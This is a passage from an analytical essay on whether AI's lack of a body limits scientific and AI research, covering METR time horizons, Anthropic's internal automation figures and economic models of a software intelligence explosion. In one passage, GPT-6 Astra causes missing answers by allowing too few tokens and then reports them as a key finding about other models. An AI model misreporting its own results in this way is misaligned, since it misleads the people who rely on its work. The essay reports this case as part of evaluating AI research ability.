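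An AI can get more out of each noisy result by combining it with what else is known about the molecule. Zitnik and her colleagues propose that AI continuously check hypotheses against new results and record the hypothesis behind each result, while scientists choose which experiments to pursue. This would help most in laboratories that now forget or misfile what they learn. Zitnik's group also describes the cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as still often anecdotal, so there is little evidence yet of how much the cycle speeds up discovery.

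### Measuring the rate

If people or robots can do the physical work, lacking a body slows an AI down in laboratory science but doesn't stop it. Few published demonstrations include the numbers needed to measure the slowdown.

Laboratories could log how each project spends its calendar time, counting only the steps that hold up the next one. The log would separate thinking, waiting for a person or machine, and waiting for something to grow, react or happen to a patient. If that last kind of waiting took 40% of the time, instant thinking and perfect robots could make the project at most 2.5 times as fast, unless the scientists found a way to use fewer or shorter experiments.

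Researchers would also need to record how many rounds of experiments had to run one after another, since a laboratory can add machines but can't run a round before it has the results that round depends on. To measure how many experiments good judgement saves, they could randomly assign teams to be led by an AI or an expert, give them the same problem and equipment, and count the experiments and days each team needs to reach a result that an independent laboratory confirms. The hours of human work per result would show how much of the remaining delay better robots could remove.

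## Does AI research itself depend on the physical world?

Most experiments in AI research are computer programs, so an AI that can write and run code can carry them out itself, without waiting for cells to grow or patients to age.

### One experiment from idea to revision

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of how the company uses Claude in its own work, describes a project in which agents went through the whole cycle. The question was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise systems that know more than they do. The strong model learns from the weak model's answers, some of which are wrong. Researchers compare its score, *s*, with the weak model's own score, *w*, and with the score the strong model gets after learning from correct answers, *c*. The share of the gap that it has recovered is

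*(s − w)/(c − w)*

If the weak model scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%, a strong model that scores 75% has recovered half of the gap. One turn of the cycle goes roughly like this:

1. **Idea:** an agent proposes a change, for example that the strong model should ignore the answers the weak model was least sure of.
2. **Code:** the agent writes the change into the training program.
3. **Training run:** computers adjust the strong model's weights.
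4. **Measurement:** another program scores the model on questions with known answers.
5. **Revision:** the agent compares the score with earlier ones, shares what it found with the other agents and picks the next change.

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. With the scores in the example, the humans' method would have scored 67% and the agents' 89%. Although people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, software did every step in the list. The result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic releases.

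### How much of each argument survives

Very little of the understanding argument applies to AI research. Its concepts are mostly mathematical, and the few that come from bodily experience can mislead. For example, people describe training as walking downhill through a landscape of errors, and many once worried that a network would get stuck in a valley. But in a landscape with billions of dimensions, spots with no way down are rare, so training can still go lower from most places where it slows.

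In AI research, the skill argument applies only to skills that don't involve the hands. Training a large model takes craft, such as knowing when a jump in the error means a bug, but the evidence is numbers and log files, which a model can also read. Anthropic gives the example of a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days. By contrast, Sam Rodriques's laboratory needed six months to trace a failure to a rubber gasket, which no log had recorded as the cause.

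The measurement argument still applies to AI research, although the instrument is a computer. Nobody can work out in advance exactly how well a new training method will do, so somebody has to run it. Intervening is unusually easy because a researcher can run the same program with and without one change, on the same data and from the same random starting point, which a biologist can't do with a cell. Testing ideas at full scale is harder. Companies try them on small models first because large runs are expensive, but some ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one, and finding out which ideas fail can occupy thousands of chips for weeks.

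### Chips, power and data

AI research therefore depends on the physical world mainly through its supply of computing power. Engineers design chips with software, and AI already helps them. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had simplified an arithmetic circuit for one of its forthcoming AI chips. But a factory still needs around three months to make an advanced chip, and a new factory takes years to build. Data centres need land, cooling and a connection to the grid. Anthropic says that chip fabrication, grid expansion and bandwidth between machines, rather than intelligence, could limit AI progress.

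The supply of AI computing power has grown quickly so far. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Companies use some of their chips to serve users and the rest, their research compute, to run experiments. More research compute allows more or larger experiments, whether people or AI systems design them.

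Data centres also need some manual work. Meta reported in 2024 that training a Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, mostly because of hardware. Software restarted the run after nearly all of these interruptions, and people had to intervene significantly only three times, but someone still has to replace the broken parts.

The other physical input is data. Models learn mostly from text that people wrote about the world they live in, and companies pay people to rate answers and write examples. A computer can generate new practice problems for a model that writes code and check its solutions, but training a model to control a robot or troubleshoot a furnace requires recordings of real robots and furnaces. Robotics research therefore depends on the physical world about as much as chemistry does.

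A disembodied AI can't supply chips, power or recordings by itself. But large industries already supply all three to human researchers, who can't make their own chips either. Lacking a body would slow AI research only if the research needed these things faster than those industries could deliver them, and if robots could have sped up the delivery.

### What a time horizon measures

The best-known evidence on how much of this work AI can do comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes half of the time.

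METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has each model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time *t*, which in its simplest form is

*P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)*

The number *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon *h* is the task length *t* at which a model succeeds half the time, so a model with a 27-hour horizon can't be relied on for 27-hour tasks. If *β* is 1, its success rate reaches 80% only on tasks of about seven hours or less. Task length means the time a person needs, and the model may finish much sooner.

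Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

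The figures for long tasks are rough. When METR (2026) revised its measure in January, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. The upper end of the plausible range for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate, and the trend changed somewhat with the mix of tasks.

Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm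 of human time, so the problem affects older models more than current ones.

A more serious limit is that METR's main tasks have checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports OpenAI's finding that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from the METR trend are 33 times as long as OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google found. Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on a different index, so part of the gap may come from his method.

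### Work without an answer key

METR also included tasks that need judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

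Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised all of the work if a person had submitted it. They had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try.

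In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot study of other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do, although its own set-up had caused them.

Hong (2026) reports on a November round with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models analysed a data centre at the level Epoch expects of a contractor. On the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

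This is a small sample from one organisation that mostly analyses data and writes about it, so it provides little evidence of how well the models would debug a training run. But choosing a question and recognising the important result are part of almost any research, including AI research.

### Would a body improve a model's judgement?

AI researchers often call this ability taste. Anthropic describes it as picking worthwhile problems, knowing which findings to believe and recognising when a line of work has failed, and considers it an advantage that people still have. Taste is tacit knowledge, because good researchers can rarely state it as rules, and students learn it by working with them. In Collins's terms it is partly relational and partly collective, but it has no somatic part, because noticing that a 22% failure rate needs explaining takes no manual skill.

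Anthropic has tried to measure one part of AI research, choosing what to do next. Its staff searched records of open-ended research for 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour. They showed models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's idea in 51% of comparisons in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview's in 64% the following April.

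The researcher's choice had room for improvement at these moments. At another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So a model might help catch a researcher's mistakes and still do worse than the researcher if it made every decision. The judge also had evidence that the researcher's path had led to a detour, but none about where the model's would have led.

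Lacking a body probably doesn't explain the weaknesses that Epoch found. Neither Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra has a body, yet one scored 17 points higher than the other. Models also got better at designing tests for METR within a year, without gaining bodies. A feature that all the models share can't explain the differences between them, though it could still impose a limit that none of them has reached.

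Training is a more promising explanation. Reinforcement learning rewards a model when it succeeds at a task, and works best where a computer can check the answer at once, as in coding and mathematics. The value of a research direction may take months to become clear, so there is little reward to learn from. A model that has practised mostly on checkable problems may learn to stop at the first answer that looks acceptable, and to trust how a problem is set up because somebody else has usually prepared it. The reused ideas may come from human raters' preference for familiar answers, which Bisht and colleagues blame for the similarity of models' hypotheses. Epoch's test can't confirm these explanations, but they fit the pattern of strengths and weaknesses better than the lack of a body does.

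An embodied theorist could reply with Chemero's point about caring. A researcher whose reputation was at risk would have rechecked the missing answers, and GPT-6 Astra had nothing at stake. That may be why people check their work, but a robot arm would not give a model a reputation. A simpler remedy may be to tell the model to explain every failed run before drawing any conclusion. Epoch could test this by repeating the pilot study with that instruction. If the mistake disappeared, the model had lacked a habit that one sentence can supply, much as Claude needed one piece of advice about bubbles at Genentech.

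### What AI companies measure and what they assert

Some of the companies' statements about automated research include no numbers. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called GPT-6 Astra the automated AI research intern he had wanted. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic claimed in May to see "early signs" of AI building itself. Anthropic's June account includes figures from different kinds of evidence.

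| Anthropic's figure | How Anthropic got it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026 | Counted lines | Lines of code are a poor measure of research |
| Engineers merged 8 times as much code a day as in 2024 | Counted lines | By Anthropic's own account, almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity |
| Research staff produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI | Polled 130 people and took the median estimate | People are bad at estimating this |
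| Claude succeeded in 76% of the most open-ended coding sessions | Had another copy of Claude judge each session | One model grades another |
| Claude made a small training program about 52 times as fast, up from 3 times a year earlier | Timed the program | Depends on how slow the original code was |

The last figure is the most reliable because a program's speed can be measured directly. Anthropic says that a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the same program four times as fast. But people chose the goal in advance, so the test doesn't measure research taste at all.

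In November Anthropic put Claude's share of its new code at over 90%, according to a headline in the newsletter that carries Linford (2026), *AI copyright shifts to live answers as Brazil halts Meta*. That may not be a real increase since May, because the 80% figure covers only code merged for production, and Anthropic's leaders were already estimating 90% or more by June with scripts and experimental code included. Anthropic also reports that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, so the extra code doesn't speed up research in proportion.

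Staff estimates deserve the most doubt. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those developers used much weaker models, and many were new to AI tools, but the trial shows how far off a sincere estimate can be. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report, which relied partly on an earlier staff survey. METR thought that the survey provided little evidence because of its sample size and how it framed the questions, and that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

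METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR extensive access to internal evidence, is the closest thing to an outside measurement. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own work on AI research probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

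Outsiders can't check the judgement about what caused the measured doubling, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on the assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the published measurement uses an internal version of Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra tie on Epoch's public index but differ by 17 points on Epoch's real work, so a doubling on the index may not mean a doubling in research ability.

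## What follows for forecasts that AI will automate AI research?

METR estimates that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before. This matters mostly because better models should do better AI research, which should produce still better models. The British mathematician I. J. Good described this feedback loop in the 1960s, writing that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" and concluding that an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow.

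*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that the loop in which AI improves AI can fade out, either because improvements get harder to find or because research runs short of something AI can't supply, such as chips.

The loop's usual name, recursive self-improvement, causes confusion. According to METR, some people use it for any case of AI helping to improve AI, and others use it only for progress that is fully automatic or explosive. Anthropic uses it for a system that can fully build its own successor, and wrote in June 2026 that this had not happened and was not inevitable. Cunningham and colleagues ask more narrowly whether AI progress would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding staff and chips.

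### Does each doubling pay for the next?

If AI systems do all of a company's research on a fixed number of chips, a software improvement that lets the chips do twice as much work in effect doubles the research staff. But the company has probably found the easiest improvements already. For example, it can gain only once from removing duplicated text from its training data.

Progress therefore accelerates only if each doubling of the total research effort to date more than doubles software efficiency. If *S* is that total effort and *A* is software efficiency, then *A = S^r*, where *r* is the number of times efficiency doubles when *S* doubles once. The automated staff grows in proportion to *A*, so each doubling of *S* takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

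*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates of *r* and adds a new one. The table shows what some of them would mean if the first doubling of research took 12 months.

| Field | *r* | Efficiency after one doubling of research | Months for the first three doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 1.8 times | 12, 13.5, 15.2 |
| Language models, Tadepalli's estimate | 1.07 | 2.1 times | 12, 11.4, 10.9 |
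| Computer vision | 1.2 | 2.3 times | 12, 10.4, 9.1 |
| Language models, an earlier estimate | 1.89 | 3.7 times | 12, 6.5, 3.5 |

At 0.83 the loop gradually runs down, and at 1.89 it becomes explosive within about two years. Tadepalli's figure of 1.07 is barely above the threshold. The efficiency of software at a given level of performance has grown about 2.51-fold a year and staff at leading AI companies about 2.36-fold, and 1.07 is the first number's logarithm divided by the second's. The plausible range runs from 0.45 to 2.52, partly because published estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten. The two growth rates also cover different years.

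Tadepalli adds a second condition, that AI must take over research tasks quickly enough, because any tasks left to people will eventually hold up the rest. Nobody has a list of all research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates the rate from METR's time horizons, on the assumption that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the remaining human work. That is probably generous, because it treats a task's length as a good guide to whether AI can do it, and the models in Epoch AI's tests failed at judgement, which doesn't depend much on length. Even so, both conditions held in only 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, a share he warns is not the probability of an explosion. In another 37%, AI took over the tasks fast enough but efficiency grew too slowly.

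Cunningham and colleagues approach the same problem using Epoch's index of benchmark scores. They calculate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared. If the index rose 15 points in a year, productivity would grow to about 3.6 times its starting level at 9% a point, and about 8 times at 15%. So on this estimate the loop was not self-sustaining in September 2026, though they think it is getting stronger. The 9% depends on how much faster engineers report working with AI. If staff overestimate this, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did, the true figure is lower.

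METR's estimate of a doubled pace does not contradict this, because Anthropic was adding chips and people during the year METR assessed. The 15% threshold concerns what would happen if Anthropic stopped adding them.

### Compute as the laboratory bench

All these calculations treat research mainly as thinking. Tadepalli's model includes the chips that run the automated researchers but not the chips that run their experiments, which he calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and that experiments used the rest. A million automated researchers at one company could therefore end up waiting for chips to test their ideas, much as chemists wait for a furnace.

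How much this matters depends on whether better thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Economists often describe the trade-off with the function

*Y = (aL^ρ + (1 − a)K^ρ)^(1/ρ)*, with *ρ = (σ − 1)/σ*

Here *Y* is research output, *L* is research labour (human or automated), *K* is research compute, and *a* is the weight on labour. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, is now between labour and compute instead of between the tasks in Jones and Tonetti's model of the economy. When *σ* is below 1, *ρ* is negative, so *L^ρ* shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and output approaches a ceiling of *(1 − a)^(1/ρ)K*, however many researchers the company runs.

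Suppose the two inputs have equal weight (*a* = 0.5) and the company starts with one unit of each, so its output is 1.

| *σ* | Output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | No ceiling |

When *σ* is 0.5, this is Amdahl's law again, with experiments as the half of the job that doesn't speed up. Small differences in *σ* change the ceiling enormously but have little effect on output at first. With ten times the labour, every value from 0.5 to 2.58 gives an output between about 2 and 5. So forecasters can't tell from the speedup at Anthropic so far, even if METR has measured it correctly, whether a ceiling lies ahead.

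The ceiling rises in proportion to *K*. A company that has reached it can go faster only by getting more chips or by getting more out of each one. A better training method can do the latter by letting the next experiment use less compute. Biology has no real equivalent, because a better language model doesn't make human cells divide faster.

### Opposite answers from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate *σ* from what AI companies buy. Their data on staff, wages and computing covered 27 company-years at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period, and the companies bought far more of it per researcher, so compute is probably a good replacement for labour. They estimated *σ* at 2.58.

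Whitfill and Wu then measured compute differently. Companies want to know whether an idea works in their largest models, so they counted how many experiments near that scale a company could run. Each experiment became more expensive because the models grew faster than compute got cheaper, and its cost rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they could not manage with fewer experiments. With this measure, the estimate of *σ* was −0.10. A negative *σ* is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a *σ* of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

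If the first answer is right, a software-only explosion is possible. If the second is right, such an explosion would require that a constant number of human researchers could already have produced explosive progress in AI research, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Neither estimate is reliable. No company publishes how much compute it uses for research, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. For the second estimate, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they concede that this could make the estimate badly wrong. A separate estimate that 90% of OpenAI's compute went into experiments implies a very different split, although the two figures may classify training runs differently. The first estimate fell from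 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute in another way, which put it below the threshold that determines whether there is a ceiling.

Researchers still have not settled the matter. The 2026 paper that Whitfill and Wu co-wrote with Cunningham describes Whitfill and Wu's earlier findings as inconclusive. Tadepalli uses 0.61 for the elasticity between research tasks, a value borrowed from a model of the whole economy, and also tests values from 0 to 0.83.

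A direct test would give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version that uses AI agents in place of people. They also suggest asking managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If doubling the researchers alone would add almost nothing, *σ* is low. The survey would be easy to run, but it would only collect opinions.

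### Forecasts of a fast acceleration

The best-known argument for an acceleration without new chips is *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), from the research organisation Forethought. Eth and Davidson assume that AI can do all of AI research, and argue from past improvements in algorithms that *r* could well be above 1. Tadepalli gives their range as 1 to 4.

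Eth and Davidson also consider two obstacles: training a new model from scratch takes months, and experiments require a lot of compute. They answer that better algorithms have made both training runs and experiments more efficient, so the obstacles may shrink as the loop proceeds. Whitfill and Wu's second measure shows a weakness in this reply. A better algorithm reduces the compute a small experiment needs, but if the company uses the same algorithm to train a more capable model with all its chips, it can run no more full-scale experiments than before. Eth and Davidson's argument is therefore strongest if small experiments predict what will happen in large models, which they often but not always do.

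In August, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that there was about a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These estimates depend on how much the first full automation speeds up research, on *r*, and on how far software is from its physical limits. None of these three factors is well known, and the probabilities are partly judgement.

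The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, forecasts dates for milestones in AI progress. The first is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's best-known member, had moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's model at the time relied on METR's time horizons. METR's February research note, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), objects that changing one assumption about those horizons could move the milestone from 2028 to 2049. The note replaces the model's 33 parameters with 8 and predicts near-complete automation of AI research in about 2032.

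The AI Futures Project's mid-2026 update uses two further methods, one based on company revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. The second takes the current speedup, subtracts one to get the gain, and assumes that the gain keeps doubling at a steady rate until coding is 20 times as fast. The table shows how long that would take from three starting points that Kokotajlo discusses.

| Current speedup of coding | Time for the gain to double | Months until 20 times |
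|---|---|---|
| 1.04 times, his rough lower bound | 5 months | 44 |
| 2 times, his median | 5 months | 21 |
| 4 times, from Anthropic's staff survey | 3.5 months | 9 |

Counted from the summer of 2026, the dates run from spring 2027 to early 2030. Kokotajlo finds it encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates, and the group's overall forecast became slightly earlier. The agreement is modest evidence, because the same people chose the parameters for all three, and the group admits it may have leaned towards its existing views. One member, who trusts the model less than the others do, lowered its 70% chance of the Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

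Even a perfect AI coder could not do all the work of a research laboratory. In the group's model, the next stage is automating research taste, and the tests by Epoch AI and METR suggest that AI is further behind on this than on coding. The group cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched experts at choosing research directions, but only on tasks with verifiable answers. Its forecasts also assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows them down. The latest version adds the time needed to train a model before a software improvement takes effect, which makes the fastest scenarios less likely.

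### Arguments for a slower and broader change

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect nearly the reverse order of events. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (March 2025), they accept that a software-only explosion might be about as likely as not if research needed only researchers, but they think it also needs experiments. In AI, experimental compute and software efficiency had both been growing by about three to four times a year, which they take as a sign, though not proof, that one depends on the other. The elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7, and they calculate that a similar value in AI research would end a software explosion before efficiency had risen tenfold.

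Manufacturing is only loosely comparable to AI research, and a fivefold increase in research output would be a big change even if it were the ceiling. But compute limits are normal elsewhere in the economy, and anyone who expects AI research to be an exception needs a reason.

Their other argument is that much of a researcher's work is physical. They judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for only six of 14 tasks that American medical scientists perform. The others involve handling toxic materials, preparing tissue, or running equipment. They conclude that by the time AI can do all of a researcher's job, it will already have taken over a large share of ordinary jobs, in what they call a "general automation explosion".

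This argument works well for medical science but poorly for AI research, which doesn't require preparing tissue. Since they wrote, AI has come to write most of the code at leading AI companies, and METR thinks it has already accelerated Anthropic's progress, well before any comparable automation in the rest of the economy. Their ordering may still prove right for laboratories. In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Erdil defended an estimate of roughly 30 years for automating everything that people can do remotely, while his colleague Tamay Besiroglu's estimate was about five years shorter. Recent progress makes 30 years look too long, but automating "everything" is a demanding standard.

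In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give a different reason for patience. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do so. In slides with the same title, Narayanan separates inventing a technology, building products with it, and the spread of those products, and he points to a big gap between models and products. People have to learn new skills and reorganise their work before a capability matters. For example, O'Reilly reports Narayanan's remark that, by Sam Altman's account, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users were using its reasoning models on a given day.

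Narayanan and Kapoor don't think recursive self-improvement would be an exception to this pattern. They also don't revise their thesis when a new model appears. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, written after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, they were puzzled that people disappointed by the model had adopted their view, because they think one product should not change anyone's long-run expectations. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, May 2026) still treated their essay as one side of the main disagreement about AI.

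Their argument is strong for hospitals, schools and factories, but the feedback loop runs inside a few companies whose employees build the tools, want to use them and don't need anyone's permission. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Slow adoption elsewhere could still hold back the loop indirectly, because companies pay for chips with revenue and investment that depend partly on customers finding the products useful.

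### AI research, laboratory science and the physical economy

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three forecasts as one. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues describe how an acceleration might begin within AI, spread to other technologies, and then reach the production of goods and services. Each step needs different things from the physical world, and the three arguments about lacking a body apply differently to each.

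| Forecast | Understanding argument | Skill argument | Measurement argument | Robots and chip factories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI automates AI research | Hardly applies | Applies to judgement, not to hands | Applies through research compute | Chip factories limit the number of experiments; robots matter little at first |
| AI automates laboratory science | Weak, except perhaps for new theories in physics | Applies to handling and repair | Applies fully | Robots run and mend equipment; more chips help mainly with planning |
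| AI automates the physical economy | Hardly applies, since most jobs need no new concepts | Applies most widely | Applies to learning what works in each place | Robots do the work and help build more robots and factories |

Faster AI research need not carry over to the other two. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce economic value. AI might become excellent at tasks with quick, checkable answers, including optimising its own software, but remain limited elsewhere by a shortage of data.

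For laboratory science, the forecast again depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution (*σ*), this time between thinking and physical work rather than between thinking and compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) models research effort as *C^0.7 × P^0.3*, where *C* is cognitive labour and *P* is physical labour and equipment. A thousand times as much thinking with the same physical inputs then gives about 126 times the effort. But this formula sets *σ* at 1, which assumes that more thinking can always raise effort without limit. With the same weights and a *σ* of 0.5, even unlimited thinking would give only 3.3 times the effort. The 0.7 comes from the share of American research spending that goes on labour, which includes physical work such as pipetting. According to the model's own notes, human labour and cognitive labour are not the same thing.

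Some models imply a longer delay for the whole economy than for laboratories. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives an example where computing power keeps growing and physical tasks take far more of it than cognitive ones. AI finishes automating cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. In between, workers still receive about half of national income, because people have to do the physical half of the work. The gap depends on numbers chosen for the example, so it doesn't predict dates, but it shows that people could keep doing physical work for decades after AI automates all cognitive work.

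The forecasts are not independent, however, because chips are physical products. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes a loop in software alone, a wider loop in which AI also improves chip technology, and a "full-stack" loop that includes chip production. Only the software loop can run without changes in factories. If *σ* is 1 or more and *r* is above 1, it could transform AI research before robots become useful. If *σ* is well below 1, it speeds up research for a while, until chip production limits further progress.

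The AI Futures Project leaves the automation of hardware out of its model, and two of its forecasters shorten their timelines for what follows the Automated Coder to account for it. They may be right that AI will eventually speed up chip production, since much of the delay lies in design, planning and diagnosing faults, which AI can do from data. But building the factory, installing its machines and connecting its power supply all depend on the kind of irregular physical work that people still do in automated laboratories.

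Suppose a company fully automates its research and *σ* is 0.7. Its research output could rise about fivefold on its existing chips, before any gains from better software. Another fivefold increase would take five times as much computing power. If the company's computing power grew 3.3-fold a year, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for total growth in AI chips, that would take about 16 months, whether or not the AI had a body.
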